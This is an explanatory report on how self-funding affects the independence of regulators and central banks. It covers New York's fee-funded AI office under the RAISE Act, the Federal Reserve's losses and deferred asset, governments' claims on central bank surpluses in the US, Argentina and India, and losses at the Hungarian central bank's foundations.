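Fees threaten a regulator's independence more when only a few companies pay them. If five companies fund the whole budget, they can easily meet and agree on what they want, and each pays enough for its complaints to worry the regulator. A regulator with thousands of payers loses little if one objects, and the payers may disagree among themselves, as the members of the stock exchange did.

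The danger is even greater when a company can move to another regulator or jurisdiction, because it takes its fees with it, and strict supervision can therefore reduce the regulator's income. Raising fees for the remaining companies can make up the loss, but it also gives them a reason to leave. The regulator then has to consider whether each new demand will drive away a company that pays large fees. Threats to leave are much less effective if companies must pay wherever they go, or if leaving means giving up a valuable market.

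How the law sets a fee can also give a regulator a motive for leniency. A regulator that receives a fixed sum for every product it approves earns more by approving more. Charging for each application, whatever the outcome, removes the direct reward for approval, although the regulator still benefits if companies expect to succeed and keep applying. Deadlines can also encourage leniency, because a regulator that loses its fees unless it decides quickly may skip slow checks, even if it earns nothing extra for an approval. The SEC's adjustable rate falls when the market grows, so it does not reward higher volume.

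Even when none of these conditions holds, the companies that fund a regulator have a direct interest in its size. A company that gets an itemised bill notices what the agency costs, which taxpayers rarely do. It can fairly complain about waste, but it can also use that complaint to attack an inspection programme it dislikes for other reasons.

Companies can still put pressure on a regulator funded by annual appropriations by working through Congress, as Levitt complained. If the regulator sets its own fees, they have to pressure it directly or persuade Congress to change the law. Self-funding therefore protects better against capture when many companies pay and none can easily leave, but it may be worse than an appropriation when most of the money comes from a few companies that can.

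### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has created an AI regulator that will charge the companies it oversees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services.

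The law covers AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the office about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

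Only these large developers pay for the office. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the department to charge them "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. No large developer may build, release or run a covered model in New York without paying its share. Smaller developers must also report incidents to the office, but the large companies pay for handling those reports.

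The act has no formula for the shares. The department could divide the total equally or by revenue, for example, and the choice would determine how much the office depends on its largest payer. The act also does not limit the total or specify whether the legislature must appropriate the money before the office can spend it. DIGIT will be closer to the FDIC if no appropriation is needed, but if one is, it will resemble the SEC, and legislators could restrict its work through the state budget.

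The state has been paying to set up the office. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. The department also takes part in the ordinary budget process, and its acting head testified to legislators about the governor's spending plan (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). These facts don't show who will control the assessments once companies start paying them.

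Few companies will pay the charge. Early in 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird named five whose models it expected the act to cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. If the office cost $10.4 million a year and these five split the bill equally, each would pay $2.08 million. If one left New York, the others would each pay $2.6 million. The charge is unlikely to make any of them leave, because even the full $10.4 million would be about 2 per cent of the revenue at which a company starts to pay.

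Leaving would also be difficult, because a company would have to stop serving customers in New York. The act applies to any covered model that a company develops, releases or operates even partly in the state, so National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that an out-of-state headquarters does not automatically exempt a company. A company cannot get under the revenue threshold by splitting up, because the law counts its affiliates' revenue.

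The office may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's. This is much weaker than a right to choose a regulator, since developers must still send DIGIT copies of their reports and the act does not exempt them from the assessments.

The office does not approve models, so it has no financial reason to approve more of them. A developer may release a model as soon as it has published the required report. The assessments depend on the office's costs, not the number of releases, so a year with many new models brings in more money only if it creates more work.

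The act is weaker on late payment. A developer that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That daily penalty does not apply to unpaid assessments, for which the office may instead impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. A large company in a dispute with the office could therefore withhold its share for some time at modest cost, unless the state enforced the ban on operating without paying.

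New York has made capture harder by dividing enforcement. The attorney general, not DIGIT, sues companies for the larger penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. A company that won over DIGIT's staff could therefore still face a lawsuit from the attorney general. But James's lawyers will depend partly on information from DIGIT, and the act only requires DIGIT to consider sharing reports.

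Secrecy could make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the office is too lenient with one of the five or so firms that pay for it. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, but it will include only anonymous, combined information on incidents. There are good reasons to keep some of this material private, including the risk of revealing security weaknesses. Inspection by a state auditor with access to the files would help.

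The fees do not make the office independent of the governor either. It reports to the head of the department, and in September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* that more staff were due to follow and that employees from elsewhere in the department had already begun the work. A governor who opposed the law could appoint people who did little to carry it out, and the developers would then be charged less.

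Some of the technical work will depend partly on donations. In November 2026 Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. Donors have no legal duty to keep giving, so the centre may be easier to influence than an office that can demand payment, particularly if a donor has a stake in a company whose systems the centre evaluates.

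From the start of 2027, Illinois will require independent audits of large developers' compliance. If the developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds too many faults could lose the client. Under New York's law, by contrast, a developer cannot replace DIGIT with a more lenient office.

The federal government is a more immediate threat to DIGIT than a boycott by the firms that fund it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Alston & Bird thought a lawsuit against the RAISE Act was likely but its outcome uncertain. The assessments may protect the office from state budget cuts, but they would end if a court struck down the law that requires them. New York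 could also lose federal money for other programmes because of the law, even if the office stayed fully funded.

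## How the Federal Reserve pays for itself, and what its losses changed

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, funds itself mainly with interest on bonds it buys with money it creates, so it does not depend on companies' payments as a fee-funded regulator does. For decades this income covered its costs every year and left a large profit for the Treasury. In September 2022 the Fed began to lose money. It kept operating as before, but the losses gave its critics a new complaint about a public body that spends without a vote in Congress.

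### From bond purchases to remittances

When the Fed buys a $1 million government bond from a bank, it pays by adding $1 million to the bank's account at the Fed. It creates this money by making the entry, without using taxes or borrowing. The balances in these accounts are called reserves. The Fed then collects interest on the bond and pays the bank interest on the reserves, usually at a lower rate.

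Banknotes are an even cheaper way to pay for bonds. When people withdraw cash, their bank exchanges some of its reserves for notes, on which the Fed pays no interest. At the end of June 2026, $2.4 trillion of notes were in circulation, and banks held $2.9 trillion in reserves. The Fed also owed $381 billion in reverse repos, which are short-term loans from money market funds, foreign central banks and others, with the Fed's securities as collateral.

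For the first half of 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported $84.8 billion of interest income and $65.4 billion of interest costs. Its operating expenses were $5.5 billion, including $221 million for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its net income was $14.1 billion.

Under federal law, the twelve regional reserve banks first use such a profit to pay dividends to the commercial banks that own their shares. These dividends came to $923 million in those six months. The reserve banks may keep a combined surplus of no more than $6.785 billion, a limit that Congress has lowered to help pay for other laws. They remit the rest to the Treasury.

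The reserve banks draw up their own budgets for operating expenses, and the Fed's board in Washington approves them.

### Why this is the strongest form of self-funding

The Fed would lose little income if its customers left. It charges banks for services such as processing payments, but these brought in only $271 million in the first half of 2026, less than 0.5 per cent of its interest income. The government pays the interest on most of the bonds the Fed holds, and missing a payment would mean defaulting on the national debt.

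The Fed can also pay its bills in a year when it has no profit, because staff, suppliers and banks all accept the money it creates. A fee-funded agency with a shortfall has to use its savings, borrow or send staff home, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in December 2018. Creating too much money would cause inflation, but the Fed's running costs are tiny compared with the amount of money in the economy.

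Congress did not have to pay to start the Fed in 1913, because banks that join the system must buy shares in their regional reserve bank, and those purchases provided the reserve banks' capital. Economists have since given a stronger reason for keeping the Fed out of the annual budget. Politicians facing an election are tempted to favor low interest rates, which help the economy in the short run but can raise inflation later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2025), many economists believe that an independent central bank is more willing to raise rates and that inflation is therefore lower and steadier. A yearly vote on the Fed's budget would let legislators punish it for an unpopular increase.

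Congress also had little financial reason to demand control over the Fed, because the Fed paid the government far more than it spent. Its largest annual remittance before 2009 was $35 billion. From 2009 to 2022 it sent the Treasury between $47 billion and $117 billion a year.

### How higher interest rates produced a loss

During the financial crisis of 2008 and again during the pandemic, the Fed cut short-term interest rates almost to zero. To help the economy further, it then bought trillions of dollars of government bonds and mortgage securities to bring down long-term rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Its holdings grew from less than $1 trillion before the crisis to about $9 trillion in 2022. It paid for these securities with new reserves, so total reserves grew too.

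While rates were low, the reserves cost little. The Fed's total interest bill for 2021 was $5.7 billion. Then inflation rose, and from March 2022 the Fed raised rates quickly to bring it down. The rate it paid on reserves rose immediately, but most of its bonds kept paying the low fixed rates from when it bought them. Its interest bill reached $102.4 billion in 2022 and $281.1 billion in 2023.

Suppose a central bank owns $1,000 of bonds that pay 2 per cent. It paid for them by issuing $300 of banknotes and $700 of reserves, which commercial banks hold. Its staff and buildings cost $3 a year.

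| | Reserves earn 1% | Reserves earn 5% | Reserves earn 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest from bonds | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Interest paid on reserves | $7 | $35 | $14 |
| Running costs | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Profit or loss | $10 profit | $18 loss | $3 profit |

When the interest rate is 1 per cent, the central bank sends the government $10. At 5 per cent it is $18 short, so it creates $18 of new reserves and records the shortfall as a deferred asset, a running total of losses that later profits must cover before remittances resume in full. If the rate then falls to 2 per cent, the central bank earns $3 a year, and the government gets nothing for six years. The wait would be slightly longer if we included the interest the central bank pays on the new reserves.

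The name "deferred asset" is confusing because nobody owes the Fed this money. An ordinary company would subtract its losses from its capital and might become insolvent. The Fed had $47.7 billion of capital at the end of June 2026 and a deferred asset of $235.5 billion, so conventional accounting would put its capital about $188 billion below zero. But the Fed's creditors cannot force it into bankruptcy, and it can always pay them in dollars.

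The Fed's running costs did not cause the losses. In the first half of 2025, it lost $13.8 billion after spending $4.9 billion on operations and $89.1 billion on interest. It would have lost money even with no operating costs.

### The losses and the time needed to repay them

The Fed returned $109 billion to the government for 2021 and $76 billion for 2022, according to Derby's *Fed reports narrowing US$19.6 billion loss for operations in 2025*. It then lost $114.6 billion in 2023, $77.5 billion in 2024 and $19.6 billion in 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that the Fed's income was negative from September 2022 to November 2025 and that remittances to the government had last fallen close to zero in 1934.

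By the end of 2025 the deferred asset had reached $243.5 billion. This is more than the sum of the three annual losses, partly because the losses began in 2022 and partly because some reserve banks returned to profit early and sent money to the Treasury while others were still losing money.

Each reserve bank has to cover the losses recorded in its own deferred asset. *Fed Q1 2026 financials finally turning the corner*, a commentary by the investment firm First Trust, reports that three of the twelve banks were making remittances in early 2026 while the total deferred asset was still growing. The Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026) lists Atlanta, Dallas and St. Louis as the banks with no losses left to cover on 19 August. New York still had $134.9 billion to cover, well over half of the total.

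The difference may come from how the two banks were funded. According to the same figures, Atlanta had issued $346 billion of banknotes and owed commercial banks only $61 billion in reserves, so most of its funding cost it nothing. New York owed $1.7 trillion in reserves, more than twice the value of its notes.

The system as a whole is profitable again because the Fed cut rates three times in late 2025 and some of its old bonds have matured. The deferred asset fell by $8 billion in the first half of 2026, to $235.5 billion. At that pace, the Fed would need almost 15 years to clear it.

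The pace was uneven, though, and nearly all of the half-year's profit came in the second quarter. Inflation adjustments on the Fed's inflation-linked bonds added $8.6 billion to its income over the six months and may have made that quarter unusually good. Later weekly figures in *Liabilities and Capital* (2026), from the St. Louis reserve bank's FRED database, show the deferred asset falling much more slowly, by only $0.8 billion in the four weeks to 19 August, to $233 billion. Clearing it at that rate would take about 22 years.

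Neither estimate is a forecast, because the Fed's income will change as rates move and bonds mature. In September 2026 the Fed raised its key rate for the first time in three years, and WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that nearly all Fed officials expected another quarter-point increase in December. Each quarter point adds about $8 billion a year to the cost of reserves and reverse repos at their August level. That is half the annual pace of repayment in early 2026, although the Fed also earns more on its newest securities when rates rise.

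Maturing bonds, by contrast, could raise the Fed's income. In August the Fed held roughly $480 billion of longer-term government debt that would mature within a year. If it replaced this debt with securities paying two percentage points more, its annual income would rise by almost $10 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's budget forecaster, projected in January 2025 that remittances would stay below $10 billion a year until fiscal year 2028. The projection does not give a date for clearing the deferred asset. In the first half of 2026, the profitable reserve banks sent the Treasury $5.2 billion, an annual rate of slightly more than $10 billion, while the whole system still had more than $230 billion of losses to cover.

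### Whether taxpayers paid for the losses

Remittances count as government revenue, so when they stop, the government has to borrow more, raise taxes or spend less. Critics describe the Fed's losses as a cost to taxpayers that Congress never approved. They also object to who received the money. First Trust's *Congress is finally waking up to the Fed's red ink* (2025) calls banks and other financial institutions "the real winners" and says they earned $43.5 billion from the Fed in the third quarter of 2025. The firm's economist Brian Wesbury had made this case in testimony to Congress that December.

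The losses are only part of the policy's effect on government revenue. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Fed's large holdings also produced the unusually high remittances of 2009 to 2022. It judges that the government's total revenue was still higher than if the Fed had never expanded its holdings. If the purchases shortened recessions, they also raised tax revenue indirectly.

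If the Fed had not bought the bonds, the government would still have issued them, and private investors would have received the interest. By buying them with reserves, the Fed in effect replaced fixed-rate government debt with debt whose cost changes with short-term rates. The public gained from this while rates were low and lost when they rose.

The critics have a stronger case about who made that decision. A government that wants to borrow at variable rates can do so openly through its Treasury, which answers to elected politicians. Here the Fed's rate-setting committee took on the risk while pursuing its own goals for jobs and inflation, and the cost reached the budget without an appropriation. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, shares some of this concern. He said in July that the large balance sheet, in his "biased view, borders on fiscal policy" (Derby, 2026, *Fed's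 Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise*).

In its May 2026 balance sheet report, the Federal Reserve (2026) said that negative income and the deferred asset do not reduce its ability to set monetary policy or meet its obligations. The Congressional Research Service largely agrees. It regards remittances as a by-product of monetary policy and warns that a central bank that tried to avoid losses might neglect employment and inflation.

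The Fed's recent decisions fit this reply. It kept rates high through 2023 and 2024 while losing almost $200 billion, and it raised them again in September 2026 even though this slowed its repayment. A body that put its own accounts first would have had a strong reason to cut rates sooner.

### Proposals to stop paying interest on reserves

Some critics want the Fed to stop paying interest on reserves, a proposal that is attractive because the sums are large. In the first half of 2026 the Fed paid $59.6 billion in interest on deposits, mostly to banks, or about $119 billion at an annual rate. If it paid nothing and everything else stayed the same, it could clear the deferred asset in about two years.

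*How Kevin Warsh could put the toothpaste back into the tube* (2026), an analysis by the research department of the bank ING, explains how the Fed came to use interest on reserves to control other interest rates. Before 2008, reserves earned nothing, so banks held as few as the rules allowed and borrowed from each other when they ran short. The Fed kept reserves scarce and adjusted the supply each day until banks were lending to each other at the rate it wanted. After the bond purchases, banks had far more reserves than they needed and little reason to borrow. The Fed now influences market rates mainly through the interest it pays on reserves, since a bank will not lend to others for less than it can earn at the Fed.

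If the Fed stopped paying interest while banks still held $2.9 trillion of reserves, the banks would try to lend the money at almost any positive rate. Short-term rates would fall towards zero, which the Fed could not accept when inflation was well above its 2 per cent target. To keep rates up, it would have to sell enough bonds to make reserves scarce again. It would lose the interest on those bonds, so it would save much less than $119 billion a year.

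Congress could instead require banks to hold a large amount of reserves without interest. This would save the Fed interest and improve its accounts, but it would effectively tax banks, which would probably pass some of the cost on to borrowers and depositors. Legislators who object to costs that Congress never voted on could at least vote openly on this tax.

### Warsh's plan for a smaller balance sheet

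Warsh has criticised the bond purchases for years. He left the Fed's board in 2011 in protest at a second round of them, according to Richter's *The Fed’s Balance Sheet under Burns, Miller, Volcker, Greenspan* (2026). As chairman he set up five task forces, one of which is studying the size and make-up of the Fed's holdings. Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) reports that he expects its recommendations to reach the rate-setting committee early in 2027. The committee as a whole will decide what to do with them.

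The Fed has already reduced its holdings from about $9 trillion to $6.7 trillion, mainly by not replacing all the securities that matured. Reducing them much further is difficult. When reserves ran low in 2019, interest rates on short-term loans jumped, and the Fed had to start buying securities again. It also resumed purchases in December 2025 to keep reserves ample and had paused them by September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). To shrink its holdings much more without such disruptions, the Fed would have to change how it controls interest rates, and regulators would have to let banks hold less emergency cash, which some people think would make the banks riskier.

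There is no agreement on how large the Fed's balance sheet should be. George Selgin of the Cato Institute told Marketplace (*Not too big, not too small*, 2026) that he could not name a figure for reserves but that it would not be in the trillions. ING calculates that returning fully to the 2005 level, when the Fed's bonds equalled about 5.5 per cent of national output, would require the Fed to sell around $4.5 trillion of securities, leaving it with less than $2 trillion. The law requires the Fed to back its $2.4 trillion of banknotes with assets, so it would have to hold other assets to cover the gap.

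A smaller balance sheet would make the Fed's income lower on average but much steadier. If the central bank in the example held only $300 of bonds to match its $300 of banknotes, it would earn $6 a year, spend $3 and send the government $3, whatever happened to interest rates. It would no longer make a $10 profit in a good year or an $18 loss in a bad one.

The Fed could pay for itself with smaller holdings than it has now. In the first half of 2026 it earned an average of 2.76 per cent on its government securities. At that rate, securities equal in value to its banknotes would bring in about $67 billion a year, roughly six times its operating expenses. The Fed could therefore shrink its balance sheet and remain financially independent, as long as people kept using cash.

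Getting there quickly would mean recording large losses. At the end of June 2026, the Fed's securities were worth $878 billion less on the market than in its accounts, because newer bonds paid more. The Fed does not count this gap as a loss while it holds the securities. If it had sold all its mortgage securities at that day's prices, it would have recorded a loss of about $317 billion, more than its deferred asset. Remittances from most reserve banks would then have stopped for many more years.

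Such sales would mostly change when the loss appears. A bond that pays too little interest costs the Fed money every year until it matures, and selling it makes the Fed take those losses at once. But a single loss of $317 billion would be harder to defend in Congress than smaller shortfalls spread over a decade, so the Fed has a political reason to wait. The wait is long because the average remaining life of its home mortgage securities was almost eight years.

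### A new agreement with the Treasury

Warsh has also called for a new agreement between the Fed and the Treasury, modelled on the one they reached in 1951. During and after the Second World War, the Fed had held down interest rates to make government borrowing cheaper. The 1951 agreement freed it to set rates for its own purposes. The Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, won this dispute with the Treasury but then resigned at President Truman's request.

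The effect of a new agreement on the Fed's income would depend on the agreement's terms. If it limited large bond purchases to emergencies and set a long-term target for the Fed's holdings, large profits and large losses would both be less likely because the Fed would have a smaller balance sheet.

The two could also agree that the Fed should hold mostly short-term government debt. Its income would then rise and fall with the interest it pays on reserves, which would remove the main cause of the recent losses. The Fed has already started to move this way. Its holdings of Treasury bills, which mature within a year, rose from about $195 billion in August 2025 to $538 billion in August 2026. But the government would take on more risk, because it would have to refinance more of its debt each year at that year's interest rates.

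An agreement would be more dangerous for the Fed's independence if it gave the Treasury a continuing say over what the Fed buys. A Treasury secretary could then press the Fed to buy long-term bonds whenever the government wanted to borrow more cheaply. The Fed would still fund itself without an annual budget vote, but the executive would influence the assets that produce its income. The 1951 agreement ended a roughly similar arrangement.

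Losses could also become a bargaining point in such talks. When the Fed sent the Treasury $109 billion a year, it could present itself as a source of revenue. Now it has to explain why most reserve banks are sending nothing, while politicians also attack the cost of its headquarters renovation and dispute whether a loss-making Fed has any "combined earnings" to fund the CFPB. None of this stopped the Fed from paying its staff or raising interest rates. President Trump has no appropriation to withhold from the Fed, but he has tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her case continues.

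## Who owns a central bank's profits and reserves

A central bank can set its own budget without the right to keep its profits. The Fed, for example, approves its own spending but normally has to pay almost all of its profit to the Treasury. Some governments have also claimed their central banks' foreign currency or the profits those banks had saved in earlier years. Hungary's central bank instead put its gains into its own foundations, where the state auditor later found heavy losses.

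### What each claim does to the balance sheet

A central bank's capital is the money its owners paid in, and its surplus is past profit that it kept. A revaluation gain is a rise in the value of gold, foreign currency or bonds that the bank still holds, so it disappears if prices fall back. Together, these three entries measure how far the bank's assets exceed its debts; they are not a separate fund of cash. Foreign reserves are actual assets, such as dollars, foreign bonds and gold, and are distinct from the reserves that commercial banks keep at the central bank.

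Suppose a central bank bought foreign reserves for 45 billion crowns and they are now worth 60 billion. It also holds 40 billion crowns of government debt. The table shows its accounts, in billions of crowns, before and after the government obtains 5 billion.

| | At the start | Government takes 5 of surplus | Government takes 5 of revaluation gains | Government borrows 5 of foreign reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
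| Foreign reserves | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Government debt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Banknotes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Commercial banks' deposits | 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Capital | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Surplus | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Revaluation gains | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

To pay out a surplus of 5 billion, the central bank credits the government's account with new money. When the government spends it, commercial banks' deposits rise by 5 billion. The central bank can remove the extra money by selling 5 billion of government debt to investors, but taxpayers then owe those investors as much as if the government had borrowed from them directly. Returning capital would have the same effect, except that the money would go to whoever contributed the capital.

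Paying out a revaluation gain also creates new money, and the gain may later disappear. If the crown strengthens and the foreign reserves lose a fifth of their value, the bank loses 12 billion, which the original gain of 15 billion would absorb. If the bank had already paid out the whole gain, the loss would wipe out its capital and surplus and leave it 2 billion short.

When the government borrows foreign reserves from the central bank to pay a foreign creditor, the bank swaps dollars for a government promise to repay. The loan creates no new crowns, and the bank's accounts still balance. But the bank has fewer dollars to support the crown or pay for imports in a crisis, and it cannot create more dollars.

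### How Congress took the Fed's surplus

From 1964 the Fed kept its surplus equal to the capital that its member banks had paid in. By late 2015 the surplus had reached $29.3 billion, and the House of Representatives voted to take all of it to help pay for a highway bill. Labonte (2015), in *Legislation Eliminating the Federal Reserve's Surplus*, notes that Congress had already taken part of the surplus in fiscal years 1997, 1998 and 2000. The Fed rebuilt it each time from later profits, reducing its payments to the Treasury by the same amount. The House plan would have permanently abolished the account.

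The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan would bring in $29 billion at once and raise the Fed's payments by another $50 billion over ten years, because the Fed would stop adding to its surplus. It subtracted $20 billion for interest the Fed would lose by selling bonds to offset the new money. On paper, the government would gain $59 billion. But the office had said that such a transfer "has no import for the fiscal status of the federal government". Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, called the plan "a budgetary sleight-of-hand". As in the example, the government would end up owing more to private investors.

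The final law, passed in December 2015, let the Fed keep $10 billion. The Federal Reserve (2016) reported that it sent the other $19.3 billion to the Treasury that month. The law also capped dividends for large member banks at the yield on ten-year Treasury notes whenever that yield was below 6 per cent. Labonte regards a dividend cut as genuine new revenue, because the money would otherwise go to private banks.

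Two laws in 2018 lowered the cap to $6.825 billion, and a 2021 law lowered it by another $40 million, according to the Federal Reserve's *Section 7. Division of Earnings*. A 2024 House bill on digital assets would have cut the cap by $15 million, according to Davis Polk's *Amendments to the Federal Reserve Act* (2024). Cuts this small look like a way to pay for other legislation rather than a judgment about how much capital the Fed needs.

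Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, told legislators that using its surplus for roads "sets a bad precedent", the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. The immediate damage was slight, since the $19.3 billion would have covered only about two months of the Fed's losses in 2023, and the Fed could record the remaining losses as a deferred asset. Congress also had a good claim to the money, because if a reserve bank closes, any surplus left after it has paid its debts, dividends and shareholders' capital belongs to the United States. Yellen's objection therefore concerned what Congress might do next, since a legislature that can take savings to fund roads may come to expect a certain profit every year.

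### Argentina's foreign reserves

Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, set up a fund by decree to pay government debt due in 2010 with $6.6 billion of the central bank's foreign reserves. Martín Redrado, the bank's governor, refused to cooperate, and she dismissed him. He announced that he was leaving, satisfied that he had done his duty.

The government's plan had some financial logic. A country that earns 1 per cent on its dollars and pays 10 per cent on its foreign debt saves money by using the dollars to repay the debt. But the saving is worthwhile only if the country will not need those dollars soon, and a government short of money is badly placed to judge that impartially.

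Weisbrot (2010), in *Central Bank Independence*, did not judge whether the plan was wise, but asked why a central bank should be independent of an elected government. The question is a fair one, because how a country uses its savings is a political choice. But Fernández's method was a poor example of democratic control, because she created the fund by decree instead of asking the legislature to pass a law.

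### India's dispute and the Jalan rule

Viral Acharya, a deputy governor of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), opened *On the Importance of Independent Regulatory Institutions* (Acharya, 2018) with Redrado's departure eight years earlier. The RBI was then in at least four public disputes with the government, by The Quint's count, including one over its capital. Acharya warned that governments that ignored central bank independence would "sooner or later incur the wrath of financial markets".

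On 19 November 2018 the board of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) decided to set up an expert committee on how much capital the bank should hold. Governor Urjit Patel left office on 10 December. Daily Excelsior's *Acharya* links his departure to differences with the government, including its interest in the RBI's capital buffers.

The committee, led by the former governor Bimal Jalan, separated revaluation gains from what the RBI calls realised equity, which consists of its capital, its reserve fund and money set aside from past income. The committee recommended keeping realised equity between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent of the balance sheet, while revaluation gains remained a separate cushion against market losses. Outlook Business' *RBI Releases Report On Review Of Economic Capital Framework* quotes the committee's view that this would make payments to the government more stable.

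In 2019 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) held realised equity equal to 6.8 per cent of its balance sheet. According to the RBI, keeping 6.5 per cent, the maximum under its rule, would have released ₹116 billion. The board chose the minimum of 5.5 per cent, which released ₹526 billion, and also paid the government the whole of that year's net income. The rule limited what the government could ask for, but the board's choice of the minimum over the maximum was still worth ₹410 billion.

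In 2025 the Reserve Bank of India's board widened the range for its risk buffer to between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent of the balance sheet. The following May it lowered the buffer from 7.5 to 6.5 per cent, which The Indian Express' *Reserve Bank of India cut its risk buffer citing macro factors* describes as the first such cut, and then approved a record dividend of ₹2.87 trillion for 2025–26 (Kumari and Panda, 2026, *RBI surplus transfer to govt hits a new high of Rs 2.87 trn*). Without the cut, the dividend would have been roughly ₹1.95 trillion, because one percentage point of the bank's balance sheet of almost ₹92 trillion was worth about ₹920 billion. The full three-point range is worth about ₹2.8 trillion, nearly as much as the dividend.

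The RBI cut its buffer when a war in West Asia had strained the government's finances. It had raised the buffer in the three previous years, partly because the economy was strong, so it was reasonable to use some of it in a bad year. But a board that had given in to the government might have made the same choice. The RBI seems to have shown some restraint, since it paid the government less than the ₹3 trillion or more that markets expected and kept the buffer two points above the minimum.

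The rule also leaves the RBI free to decide when to sell assets. The Telegraph India's *Fiscal math gets tighter* reports that analysts think the RBI probably made large gains in 2025–26 by selling dollars to support the rupee. When a central bank sells dollars for more than it paid, the revaluation gain becomes ordinary income that it can pay to the government. The RBI had a monetary reason for those sales, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a future board was selling dollars mainly to increase the dividend.

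### Hungary's central bank foundations

Hungary's central bank, the MNB, spent its gains outside the state budget. In 2014, under Governor György Matolcsy, it gave six new foundations 266.4 billion forints (about €650 million at the 2025 exchange rate), according to Telex's *Hungarian National Bank foundation investigated for malfeasance* (2025). Prosecutors say the money came from the bank's exchange-rate gains. The foundations, which later merged into one, were supposed to support economic education and research and to invest cautiously.

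The merged foundation lent most of its money to Optima, an investment company it owned, by buying a 20-year bond. Optima raised more from a university foundation and banks, and came to manage nearly 500 billion forints. It invested through private equity funds and companies in several countries. The State Audit Office of Hungary found no rational economic reason for this structure and said it made the real value of the assets almost impossible to assess.

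In April 2020 the foundation's trustees approved the purchase of shares in GTC, a Polish property company, within hours. The share price was already falling, but Optima's group paid 31 per cent above the market price, a premium of almost 60 billion forints. The proposal promised an 11 per cent return but did not show how it was calculated. Dividends averaged 2 per cent of the cost, and by the end of 2024 the shares had lost 162 billion forints in value.

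The foundation nevertheless kept Optima's bond in its accounts at the original price. The auditor said the foundation should have written the bond down by as much as 150 billion forints in 2024. Deutschlandfunk's *Korruptionsfall in Ungarn* (2026) reports that about half a billion euros of public money disappeared. However, much of the loss in the auditor's report is a fall in the value of investments, which does not by itself show that anyone stole the money.

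The MNB could give the money away without asking parliament for an appropriation, and nobody had to explain the results each year. As founder, it was entitled to reports, but those it received were incomplete, and one account of a decision involving hundreds of billions of forints left out the amount. The MNB's executive board began to check properly only in spring 2024, after the auditor contacted it. Matolcsy has argued that the bank had no legal right to interfere because the foundations "acted independently", according to ČT24's *Maďarské úřady zadržely šéfa centrální banky z Orbánovy éry*. If he is right, the bank gave up control of public money without ensuring that anyone else would oversee it.

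Hungary had outside inspectors, but they acted late or examined the wrong things. Telex's *An inconceivable mistake* (2025) reports that the same audit office found the foundations in order in 2018. One of the office's earlier reports concluded that a foundation's organisation and internal rules followed the law, which is little evidence that its investments were sound. In 2016 a member of the governing party also proposed a law to stop the public from seeing what the foundations spent.

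The auditor filed a criminal complaint in March 2025, while Matolcsy's ally Viktor Orbán was still prime minister. Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and in May police and prosecutors seized about 92 billion forints in cash and securities, according to tportal's *Teške malverzacije u Mađarskoj*. They detained Matolcsy in October on suspicion of economic fraud and using a forged document.

Prosecutors allege that a private equity fund linked to Optima signed a sham securities loan on 28 February 2025, György Matolcsy's second-to-last working day. According to Infostart's *Matolcsy György letartóztatásának meghosszabbítását indítványozták* (2026), they say the loan was meant to keep the foundation's assets under his influence so that he and his son could profit from investing them. Matolcsy denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty. In late November a Budapest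 court refused him bail and extended his detention to 23 February 2027, but Infostart's *Meghosszabbították Matolcsy György letartóztatását* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final.

### Why central banks avoid small losses

Even without a dispute, a central bank may adjust its accounts to avoid trouble with politicians. Goncharov, Ioannidou and Schmalz (2023), in *(Why) Do Central Banks Care about Their Profits?*, found that central banks reported tiny profits much more often than tiny losses. The two should be about equally common if luck and markets alone determined profits.

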